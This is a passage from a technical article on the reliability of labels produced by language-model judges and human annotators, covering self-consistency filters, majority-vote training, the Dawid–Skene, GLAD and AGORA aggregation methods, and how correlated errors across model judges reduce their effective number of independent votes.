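Some of the inconsistency seems to come from shifting criteria. When judges wrote down their criteria once per question and applied the same criteria to every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1% and the changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

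Feng and colleagues argue that Sage can also stand in for a test of accuracy, since contradictory verdicts can't all be right. On 599 questions with known correct preferences, the 13 judges' error rates correlated at 0.88 with the number of changes they needed. This is good evidence that more capable judges tend to be more consistent. The correlation doesn't show which of a given judge's stable verdicts are correct, and a judge that ranked answers only by length would never contradict itself.

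### Keeping labels that recur in four of five runs

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used repeated runs to replace human labels. A cognitive distortion is a biased pattern of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. The dataset has 2,530 messages from people seeking a therapist's advice. Its two human annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the messages they both labelled.

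Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o five times on each message, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and with two prompts. They kept labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs. Agreement between runs, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4 at 0.5 to about 0.52 for GPT-4o at 0.7. After they removed messages without a clear label under both prompts, 94% of the dataset remained for GPT-4 at 0.5 and 75% for GPT-4o at 0.7.

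A judge can agree with itself in every run and still be wrong. In one message, a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices. With one of the prompts and a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4 labelled the message "personalization", which means taking undue blame for outside events, in all five runs. GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five runs, so both results passed the filter even though at least one was wrong.

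The researchers then trained small classifiers on the labels. In naming the main distortion, a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.559 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.384 for one trained on the human labels. But they tested each classifier on labels from the same source as its training data, so the result shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. Labels based on length would also be easier to predict.

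Three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed, but their reviews did not settle which labels were better. The experts divided their support almost evenly between the two sets of labels and agreed little with one another (a kappa of 0.20). One of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases.

### Stability and accuracy across 25 evaluators

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) measured stability and accuracy on the same items. The items were 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations, each pair containing one designed to be better. In each of three runs, 25 models scored every conversation separately from 0 to 1. A model was right about a pair if it gave the better conversation a higher score, so ties counted as errors. The deviation below is the standard deviation of a conversation's three scores, averaged over all conversations.

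| Model | Deviation between runs | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.000 | 78.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.016 | 70.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.023 | 85.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.052 | 79.4% | 7.8% |

Choosing the most stable model would mean picking Claude Haiku 4.5 over the more accurate Claude Opus 5. Llama 3.1 8B was also more stable than Opus 5, but it was right about half as often. Llama's scores were more stable partly because it used only 12 different scores, while Opus 5 used 69. A coarse scale hides small variations between runs and produces more ties.

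Temperature also affects the deviation. Chang and colleagues set it to 0 where they could, but recent GPT models don't allow this, so the figure for GPT-5.4 nano isn't directly comparable with the others. In Sunkavalli's essay study, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, but moved average strictness by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Lowering the temperature therefore made the judges look more consistent without correcting their bias.

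### From a stable label to a correct one

The argument for trusting stable labels has three premises, each of which can fail.

It is reasonable to infer that a judge gives a recurring label a high probability if the runs are random samples and there are enough of them. If ten out of ten runs agree, the label's probability is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If three out of three agree, the lower bound is only 37%. At temperature 0 the runs are not random samples, because the model always chooses the most probable word. A label with a probability of 51% could then recur every time.

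The probability often depends on incidental features of the prompt. Under the other prompt in the distortion study, GPT-4o at the same temperature found no distortion in the mother's message in only three of five runs. Even consistently correct answers can change when the context does. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

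*A label with a high probability is usually correct.* This may be true for a particular judge and task, but more runs of the same judge can't establish it. Testing it requires comparing a sample of the judge's stable labels with labels from another source. The first two premises hold for Judge B and the judge that rewards length, but this one doesn't.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

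Some researchers go further and use a model's most frequent answers to train the model itself. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this method, test-time reinforcement learning, for problems without known answers. The model attempts a problem *N* times, and its most frequent final answer *y\** becomes the provisional label. As *TTVS* (2026) sets out, each attempt with answer *a*ᵢ then earns a reward of

*r*ᵢ = 1 if *a*ᵢ = *y\**, and 0 otherwise.

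Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats. *TTRL* reports consistent improvements across a variety of models and tasks.

Such gains can coexist with lasting damage. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 60% of its attempts. On a geometry problem, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer to each problem, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model now always gets the geometry problem wrong. Because it is perfectly self-consistent on both problems, a filter based on self-consistency could no longer separate the two.

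*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. It also reports that performance collapsed as training continued. The proof treats each prompt separately, but training on one problem also changes how the model answers others, which could correct a wrong majority answer or create a new one.

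Later studies describe similar failures. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the repeated reinforcement of early mistakes "confirmation collapse". To counter this, its method bases rewards on the whole distribution of answers and gives less frequent answers a chance to become more common. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong majority labels as a fixed problem, when the problem can get worse during training.

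*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) takes the more favourable view that majority-vote rewards track rewards based on verified answers. One possible reason is that a wrong majority label still gives many attempts the right reward. Suppose three of ten attempts share a wrong answer, two are correct, and five give other wrong answers. Majority voting gives the wrong reward to the first five attempts, but the other five correctly receive 0.

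Themis avoids this feedback loop, even though its preference training favours the most frequent rating, because GPT-4's ratings stayed the same while Themis learned.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in majority labels into two parts, much as in the example of Judges A and B. The first comes from taking too few samples, and the second remains however many samples are taken, because the model's most frequent answer is wrong. They conclude that the second part generally can't be identified without outside labels, so their method makes training more cautious only where another set of samples might change the vote. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

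## Why agreement between independent annotators is evidence

Repeated runs of one judge share its systematic errors. A second annotator with different weaknesses is a better check, because two annotators who make mistakes on different items will rarely agree on a wrong label. This argument assumes that each annotator does better than chance, that all of them answer the same question, and that their errors are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that, among items with the same true label, an error by one annotator doesn't change the probability of an error by another.

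### The arithmetic of agreement

Ann and Ben sort summaries into coherent and incoherent. Half the summaries are coherent, and each annotator is right 80% of the time on both kinds. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the summaries and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two labels to choose from, they agree in both cases, so an agreement filter keeps 68% of the summaries, and 0.64 / 0.68 = 94.1% of the surviving labels are correct. For annotators with accuracies *p* and *q*,

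yield = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

accuracy of the surviving labels = *pq* / yield.

Only the errors have to be independent. The labels should be related because both annotators judge the same summaries, which is why Ann and Ben agree on 68% of them instead of the 50% that coin tosses would give. Their kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. Many projects would reject such a low value, yet 94% of the labels Ann and Ben agree on are correct. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue more generally that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

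Adding annotators with the same accuracy gives these results for 1,000 summaries:

| Rule | Kept | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Two must agree | 680 | 640 | 40 | 94.1% |
| Three must agree | 520 | 512 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Five must agree | 328 | 328 | under 1 | 99.9% |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 896 | 104 | 89.6% |
| Majority of five | 1,000 | 942 | 58 | 94.2% |

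Each stricter agreement rule removes more correct labels per wrong label than the rule before it. Requiring a second annotator to agree removes 160 correct labels and 160 wrong ones. Requiring a third removes 128 correct labels and 32 wrong ones, or four correct for each wrong. Going from three annotators to five removes about 24 correct labels for each wrong one.

A majority vote of five annotators is as accurate as agreement between two, and it keeps every summary. But it takes five labels per usable summary, while the two-annotator filter takes about three (2,000 labels for 680 summaries). The filter therefore suits a project with plenty of text and little money for labelling, while voting is better for a project that needs to keep every summary.

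Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more labels to choose from. If Ann and Ben use five ratings and spread their errors evenly over the four wrong ones, they choose the same wrong rating on only 1% of items, and 98.5% of the labels they agree on are correct. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern of errors the one-coin model. Real rating errors are less evenly spread. Two people who misjudge a text that deserves a 4 will often both give it a 3, so the accuracy of agreed ratings should fall between 94.1% and 98.5%.

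### When a premise fails

If Ben tosses a coin, he and Ann agree on half the summaries, and Ann is still right on 80% of those, so the filter discards half the data without improving accuracy. If both are right only 40% of the time, the labels they agree on are 31% correct, which is worse than either annotator alone. In the extreme case that Passonneau and Carpenter describe, two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

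Even annotators who are well above chance can produce unreliable labels for a rare category. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 summaries are incoherent, and Ann and Ben are still right 80% of the time on both kinds. They will agree on "incoherent" for 32 of the 50 incoherent summaries and for 38 of the 950 coherent ones, so fewer than half of the "incoherent" labels they agree on are correct. Overall, 94.1% of the labels they agree on are correct, because most of them are "coherent".

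Now suppose Ann and Ben always label correctly but answer different questions. Ann judges whether the sentences of a story fit together, and Ben judges whether its plot makes sense. Filtering by agreement removes every story that passes one test and fails the other, although both labels are right. A judge trained on the remaining stories has no examples from which to learn the difference between the two qualities. If Ann and Ben instead both misread the question and judge grammar, they will agree often, and the filter will keep labels that are accurate about grammar but don't measure the intended quality.

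If Ben copied Ann, they would agree on everything and be right 80% of the time, so his labels would add no information. Annotators who never see one another's work can also make dependent errors, because some items are hard for all of them. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project to mark names in text in which different annotators tended to miss the same obscure names. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) therefore tests whether language models still err together after allowing for the difficulty of each item. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that methods assuming conditional independence can fall short of the best possible accuracy however many judges there are, because they count a shared failure as several separate pieces of evidence.

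### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

The calculations so far take the annotators' accuracies as given. In practice nobody knows them, but if the premises hold, three annotators' rates of agreement are enough to work them out.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that annotator *i* answers a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is true, and let *cᵢ* = 2*pᵢ* − 1. A coin-tosser has *c* = 0 and a perfect annotator has *c* = 1. If *Aᵢⱼ* is the rate at which annotators *i* and *j* agree, the formula for yield becomes

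2*Aᵢⱼ* − 1 = *cᵢcⱼ*.

Suppose Ann agrees with Ben and with a third annotator, Cal, on 68% of summaries each, while Ben and Cal agree on 58%. The product is 0.36 for each pair that includes Ann and 0.16 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives *c*² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81 for Ann. The positive root is *c* = 0.9, so Ann is right 95% of the time. Ben and Cal are each right 70% of the time.

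Two annotators are not enough to work out how accurate each one is, because their agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. If Ann and Ben agree on 68% of items, they could both be right 80% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 68% of the time. The human-model comparison in Themis sets GPT-4's rating against a single human one, so their agreement rate cannot show which is more accurate.

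### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed their weighting method for medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently. It allows for any number of categories and gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true kind. It works as follows:

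1. Give every item a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Use these labels to estimate *π*(*k*), the share of items whose true label is *k*, and *θⱼ*(*k*, *l*), the probability that annotator *j* gives label *l* to an item whose true label is *k*.
3. Recompute the probability of each possible label for each item. If annotator *j* gave the item label *yⱼ*, the probability that its true label is *k* is proportional to *π*(*k*) × *θ*₁(*k*, *y*₁) × *θ*₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …, with one factor for each annotator.
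4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, using the probabilities in place of the provisional labels. An item that is 64% likely to be coherent counts as 0.64 of a coherent item and 0.36 of an incoherent one.

Multiplying the annotators' factors together in step 3 is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent.

A confusion matrix gives more information about an annotator than a single accuracy score does. A lenient annotator might call 95% of coherent summaries coherent, but also 50% of incoherent ones. A "coherent" verdict from this annotator multiplies the odds that a summary is coherent by only 1.9, while an "incoherent" verdict multiplies the odds that it is incoherent by 10. An ordinary agreement filter treats the two verdicts as equally informative.

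### A worked example

Ann, Ben and Cal have labelled 200 summaries, with the rates of agreement given above:

| Who agrees | Majority says coherent | Majority says incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | 47 |
| Ann and Ben, against Cal | 21 | 21 |
| Ann and Cal, against Ben | 21 | 21 |
| Ben and Cal, against Ann | 11 | 11 |

Majority voting labels 100 summaries coherent and 100 incoherent. In each group, Ann gave the majority's label to 89 summaries, while Ben and Cal each gave it to 79. Step 2 therefore puts Ann's accuracy at 89% and the others' at 79%.

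Now take a summary that Ben and Cal call coherent and Ann calls incoherent. Step 3 gives

coherent: 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.0343

incoherent: 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0196.

The probability that it is coherent is 0.0343 / (0.0343 + 0.0196), or 64%. The majority vote had given this label a probability of 100%. Each further round lowers the estimated accuracies of Ben and Cal, which had been raised by outvoting Ann. The probability drops just below 50% in the third round and eventually settles at 22%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and the final estimates match the accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70% worked out from the rates of agreement.

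| Who agrees | Summaries | Majority label correct, after one round | Majority label correct, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 94 | 99% | 99% |
| Ann and one other | 84 | 89% | 95% |
| Ben and Cal, against Ann | 22 | 64% | 22% |

A probability threshold turns these results into a filter. If the premises hold, the choices are:

| Rule | Kept | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 200 | 88.9% |
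| Most probable label | 200 | 95.0% |
| Most probable label, if at least 90% likely | 178 | 97.1% |
| All three must agree | 94 | 99.0% |

The 90% threshold keeps nearly twice as many summaries as unanimity because it accepts Ann's label when one other annotator agrees with her. The majority vote is less accurate than Ann alone.

Passonneau and Carpenter used this method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. For the verb "ask", trained annotators had an alpha of only 0.20, but the model gave 83% of the sentences a label with a probability of at least 0.99. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the trained annotators. However, the probabilities come from the model's assumptions, not from a check against known answers. With 25 factors to multiply, even slight dependence between annotators can make a label look far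 more certain than it is. Passonneau and Carpenter chose not to model item difficulty, but acknowledge that doing so would have been more realistic.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when several language models label the same items and each may have its own systematic biases. The method can correct these biases only if the models don't share them.

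### Why the labels alone cannot expose a mistaken majority

The value of *c*² for Ann was 0.81, so *c* could be either 0.9 or −0.9. If Ann were right 5% of the time, and Ben and Cal 30%, they would produce exactly the same table of 200 summaries, with every true label reversed. More labels from the same annotators could not distinguish the two cases, however many they added. Starting Dawid–Skene from majority votes normally leads it to the solution in which the majority is usually right, but choosing that solution assumes that the majority is usually right. The starting point also matters because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, the procedure is only guaranteed to find a locally best solution, which may not be the best overall.

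*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines what agreement can prove without assumptions about how errors arise. If two judges disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every question, they could both have any score from zero to full marks. Disagreement can therefore trigger an alarm without an answer key. Two judges who are each right on at least 90 of 100 questions make at most 20 errors between them, so if they disagree on more than 20 questions, at least one judge scored below 90. But the alarm does not go off if both give the same wrong answers.

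A total reversal is unlikely with competent annotators. They are more likely to all rely partly on the same irrelevant feature, such as length. Dawid–Skene infers a hidden category that explains why the annotators agree, but the labels don't show whether that category is coherence or length. An annotator who ignored length would then get a lower estimated accuracy than the rest.

If another model is used to check the result, someone then has to check that model. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, calls this an endless chain of validation. A few trustworthy gold labels can end it. If the majority is right 89% of the time, it will get more than half of ten randomly chosen gold items right over 99% of the time, which is enough to rule out a reversal. Finding a narrower shared error takes many more gold labels. If the majority is wrong about one kind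 of text that makes up 5% of the items, a random sample of ten will contain no such text 60% of the time.

### Allowing for hard items

Dawid–Skene gives an annotator the same error rates on every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop this assumption in a model called GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. For yes-or-no questions, the probability that annotator *i* labels item *j* correctly is

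1 / (1 + *e*^(−*αᵢβⱼ*)),

where *αᵢ* is the annotator's ability and *βⱼ* is positive and larger for easier items. An ability of 0 means guessing, and a negative one means being wrong more often than right. GLAD estimates abilities, difficulties and labels together, in alternating steps like those of Dawid–Skene.

Agreement can therefore be stronger evidence on one item than on another. Two annotators with an ability of 2 are each right 88% of the time when *β* is 1 and 62% of the time when *β* is 0.25. If they agree, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, their label is 98% likely to be correct on the easier item and 73% on the harder one.

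In one simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half the images were easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would almost never fail at that ratio, and the reported errors fit a ratio of 1 to 25 instead.

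Dawid–Skene does worse here because the easy images make the bad annotators look more accurate than they are on the hard ones. Averaged over both halves, the bad annotators are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, which would justify giving a good annotator's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, a good annotator's vote should get about 18 times the weight.

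The gain was smaller on real data. Crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts labeled the same photographs. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and majority voting on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

GLAD infers difficulty largely from disagreement, so if every annotator makes the same mistake on an item, the item looks easy and the wrong label looks nearly certain. Its formula also can't represent trick questions, because difficulty can lower a competent annotator's accuracy towards 50% but never below it. Like Dawid–Skene, GLAD needs an outside assumption to rule out a reversal, and Whitehill and colleagues supply one with a prior that makes negative abilities unlikely. Even with such an assumption, the labels may not determine all of a model's parameters. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation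 and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that whether they do was still an open question for models with item difficulty.

### Correcting disputed labels instead of discarding them

The methods above use only the labels. A model that also takes the items as input can use patterns in them to estimate which label is correct.

*Collaborative Refining for Learning from Inaccurate Labels* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate small model on each annotator's labels. When annotators disagree about an item, each model calculates a loss, which measures how badly its own annotator's label fits the pattern the model has learned. The method keeps the label with the smallest loss. For example, if Ann's label for a story fits her usual pattern and Ben's departs from his, the method keeps Ann's label.

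The method also filters the items on which everyone agrees, because annotators with similar defects can agree on a wrong label. It combines the losses from all the small models and keeps the 80% of agreed items with the lowest scores, with some allowance for items on which the losses vary widely.

Han and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest loss finds the correct label if each annotator is right more than half the time on both positive and negative items, and errors depend only on an item's true label. They report better results than earlier methods, but some of their tests don't meet the proof's conditions. In one set-up, the three simulated annotators correctly label only 30%, 40% and 50% of the positive items.

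*Label Selection Approach to Learning from Crowds* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2023) trains a neural network to learn which annotators' labels to use while it learns the task. In one test, its best version classified 83.9% of images correctly, compared with 82.4% for an established method and 90.7% for training on the true labels. The network gives more weight to labels that match its own predictions, so an early mistake could reinforce itself, as a wrong majority answer can in test-time reinforcement learning.

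### AGORA and rating scales

Dawid–Skene treats ratings from 1 to 5 as five unrelated categories and has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. A test set of a few hundred texts may contain too few examples of some ratings to do this well. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the number to five by using the order of the ratings. The method assumes that each text has an underlying quality *θ*, and that the probability that a judge gives it a rating of at least *k* is

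1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*αθ* − *βₖ*))).

Here *α* measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the four thresholds *βₖ* are higher for stricter judges, so a 4 from a strict judge indicates higher quality than a 4 from a lenient one. AGORA alternates between estimating the texts' quality and the judges' parameters, and it gives almost no weight to a judge whose ratings barely respond to quality. It also estimates how qualities such as coherence and relevance are correlated, so it can use a text's ratings for one to help estimate the other.

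Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten language models. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings, first with only 50 texts and then with the whole dataset:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
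| GLAD | 0.510 / 0.537 | 0.718 / 0.712 | 0.445 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

With 50 texts, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple mean on all three datasets, while AGORA did better than the mean. On the full datasets, AGORA's lead over Dawid–Skene shrank to between 0.001 and 0.012. However, Ahn calculates that for one simulated panel using a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene would eventually need about 12 times as many texts as AGORA to reach the same accuracy, even though Dawid–Skene's assumptions were correct.

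Simpler methods come close to AGORA on some of the data. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others and averaging the rest gave 0.538 and 0.562 on SummEval, about three-quarters of AGORA's gain over the plain mean. The best single judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.566 on the full dataset, almost the same as AGORA's average of 0.568. But finding the best judge requires human ratings, which AGORA doesn't use.

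AGORA still depends on the premises behind simple agreement. It assumes that every judge's ratings rise with quality, and it reverses its estimates if they run opposite to the judges' mean rating, so it also depends on the majority being broadly right. It also assumes that the judges' ratings are independent once the quality of a text is fixed. Ahn checked panels that contained two models from the same family, which may share errors, and AGORA beat the mean in 96% of them. This shows that the weights remain useful on such panels, but not that they remove shared errors, which affect the mean as well. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all its judges share.

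## When annotators make the same mistakes

When the same features of a text mislead several annotators, an agreement filter keeps more items, but a larger share of the labels it keeps are wrong. The size of this increase depends on how strongly the annotators' errors are correlated.

### From correlation to accuracy

Take Ann and Ben again, each of whom is right about 80% of the summaries. Write 1 for each summary that Ann gets wrong and 0 for each that she gets right, and do the same for Ben. The phi coefficient, *φ*, is the correlation between the two lists. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *b* is the share of items that both get wrong,

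*φ* = (*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

It is 0 when the errors overlap only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when both annotators err on exactly the same items. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = *e*₁*e*₂ + *φ* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Suppose *φ* is 0.39, about the average that Kohli measured among nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Ann and Ben are then both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.16 = 10.24% of the summaries. Each is wrong alone on another 20% − 10.24% = 9.76%, so they disagree on 19.52% and agree on 80.48%. They are both right on 80.48% − 10.24% = 70.24%, so 0.7024 / 0.8048 = 87.3% of the labels they agree on are correct.

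| *φ* | Both wrong | Agree | Accuracy of agreed labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 68.0% | 94.1% | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 7.2% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 0.49 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 1.00 |

The kappa column assumes that half the summaries are coherent and that coherent and incoherent summaries are equally hard to label. A project that chose annotators by kappa would prefer the pair with a *φ* of 0.60 to the pair with independent errors, even though the labels it kept after filtering would be wrong more than two and a half times as often.

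*φ* can be positive even when conditional independence holds. If Ann and Ben each mislabel 5% of coherent summaries and 35% of incoherent ones, independently within each group, *φ* is 0.14 because both make most of their errors on incoherent summaries. Dawid–Skene can allow for that pattern, unlike a simple agreement filter. The formula above gives the filter's losses whatever the cause of the correlation.

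### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, the usual summary is the effective number of votes, which comes from survey sampling. Suppose *k* annotators have errors with the same variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the panel's average error has a variance of *v*/*k*. If the average correlation between pairs is *φ̄*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*. The number of independent annotators that would give the same variance is

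effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*).

Ann and Ben, with a *φ* of 0.39, count as 2 / 1.39 ≈ 1.4 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation raises this number towards 1/*φ̄*, which here is about 2.6, but never past it.

The formula applies to errors, so using it requires knowing which labels are wrong. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges and derives a limit of 1.4 to 2.0 effective judges, but it appears to use correlations between the judges' scores rather than between their errors. Scores should be correlated because some texts are better than others, so this method would count two perfect judges as one.

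The effective number of votes also averages over all items, so it may not show where an extra check would help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges of computer code with a signal from an outside check. Changing one vote can reverse a majority only when the panel splits 4–3, and on those items the signal raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A less accurate signal, tested on ten times as many items, also improved the panel's accuracy but produced no clear change in the effective number of votes.

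### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel had nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item also had 100 human labels, and Kohli took the majority label as gold. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they pick the better of two explanations. A fourth test used RewardBench, where they compare two answers.

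| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average *φ* | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the main dataset, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Independent judges would also have been unanimous far less often. If each were right 68% of the time, all nine would be right on about 3% of items, whereas these judges were all right on 29%. Because the judges tend to be right and wrong on the same items, a unanimity filter keeps many more labels than it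 would with independent judges, but those labels are much less accurate than users might expect.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority vote, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly above it. Weighting judges by their accuracy on gold labels raised the MNLI score by 0.2 points. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Relying on the best single judge worked better on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge requires gold labels.

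Asking the judges to reason before they answered raised the average *φ* on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

Annotators may make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items into three levels of human disagreement before predicting the panel's accuracy. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard items are for models, so the true share may be larger. Whatever the cause of the errors, the 29 wrong labels would still pass a unanimity filter.

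The choice of gold label is a more serious problem. When 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges who all choose the second are counted as sharing an error, even though 40 people agree with them. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the MNLI items. On those clearer items, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, somewhat more than on the whole set but still far from nine.

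### Mixing model families

Choosing judges from different companies does not necessarily keep them from making the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The two pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, while the other pairs averaged 0.39. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

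*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, gives more support to mixing model families. Correlations between its 21 judge set-ups averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and the panel beat every individual judge. The within-family pairs seem to include the same model with different prompts, which would explain much of the contrast with Kohli. Even so, the 21 set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

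A lower correlation may also make little difference to the number of shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

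This is because part of the overlap in the formula for *b* comes from the error rates alone, and a less correlated partner may also be less accurate. If Ann and Ben are each right 80% of the time, reducing *φ* from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the accuracy of their agreed labels from 87.7% to 89.3%. Keeping *φ* at 0.36 but raising each annotator's accuracy to 85% would increase it to 91.8%.

Choosing judges for both accuracy and variety can still help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) searched for panels of five or seven that improved on taking the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. However, the search needed gold labels.

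### A comparison with human panels

Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the models. The published data pool the 100 labels for each item, so Kohli simulated the panels' ten annotators by drawing ten labels per item from the pool. Each simulated annotator is in effect a different random person on every item, with no lasting habits or blind spots.

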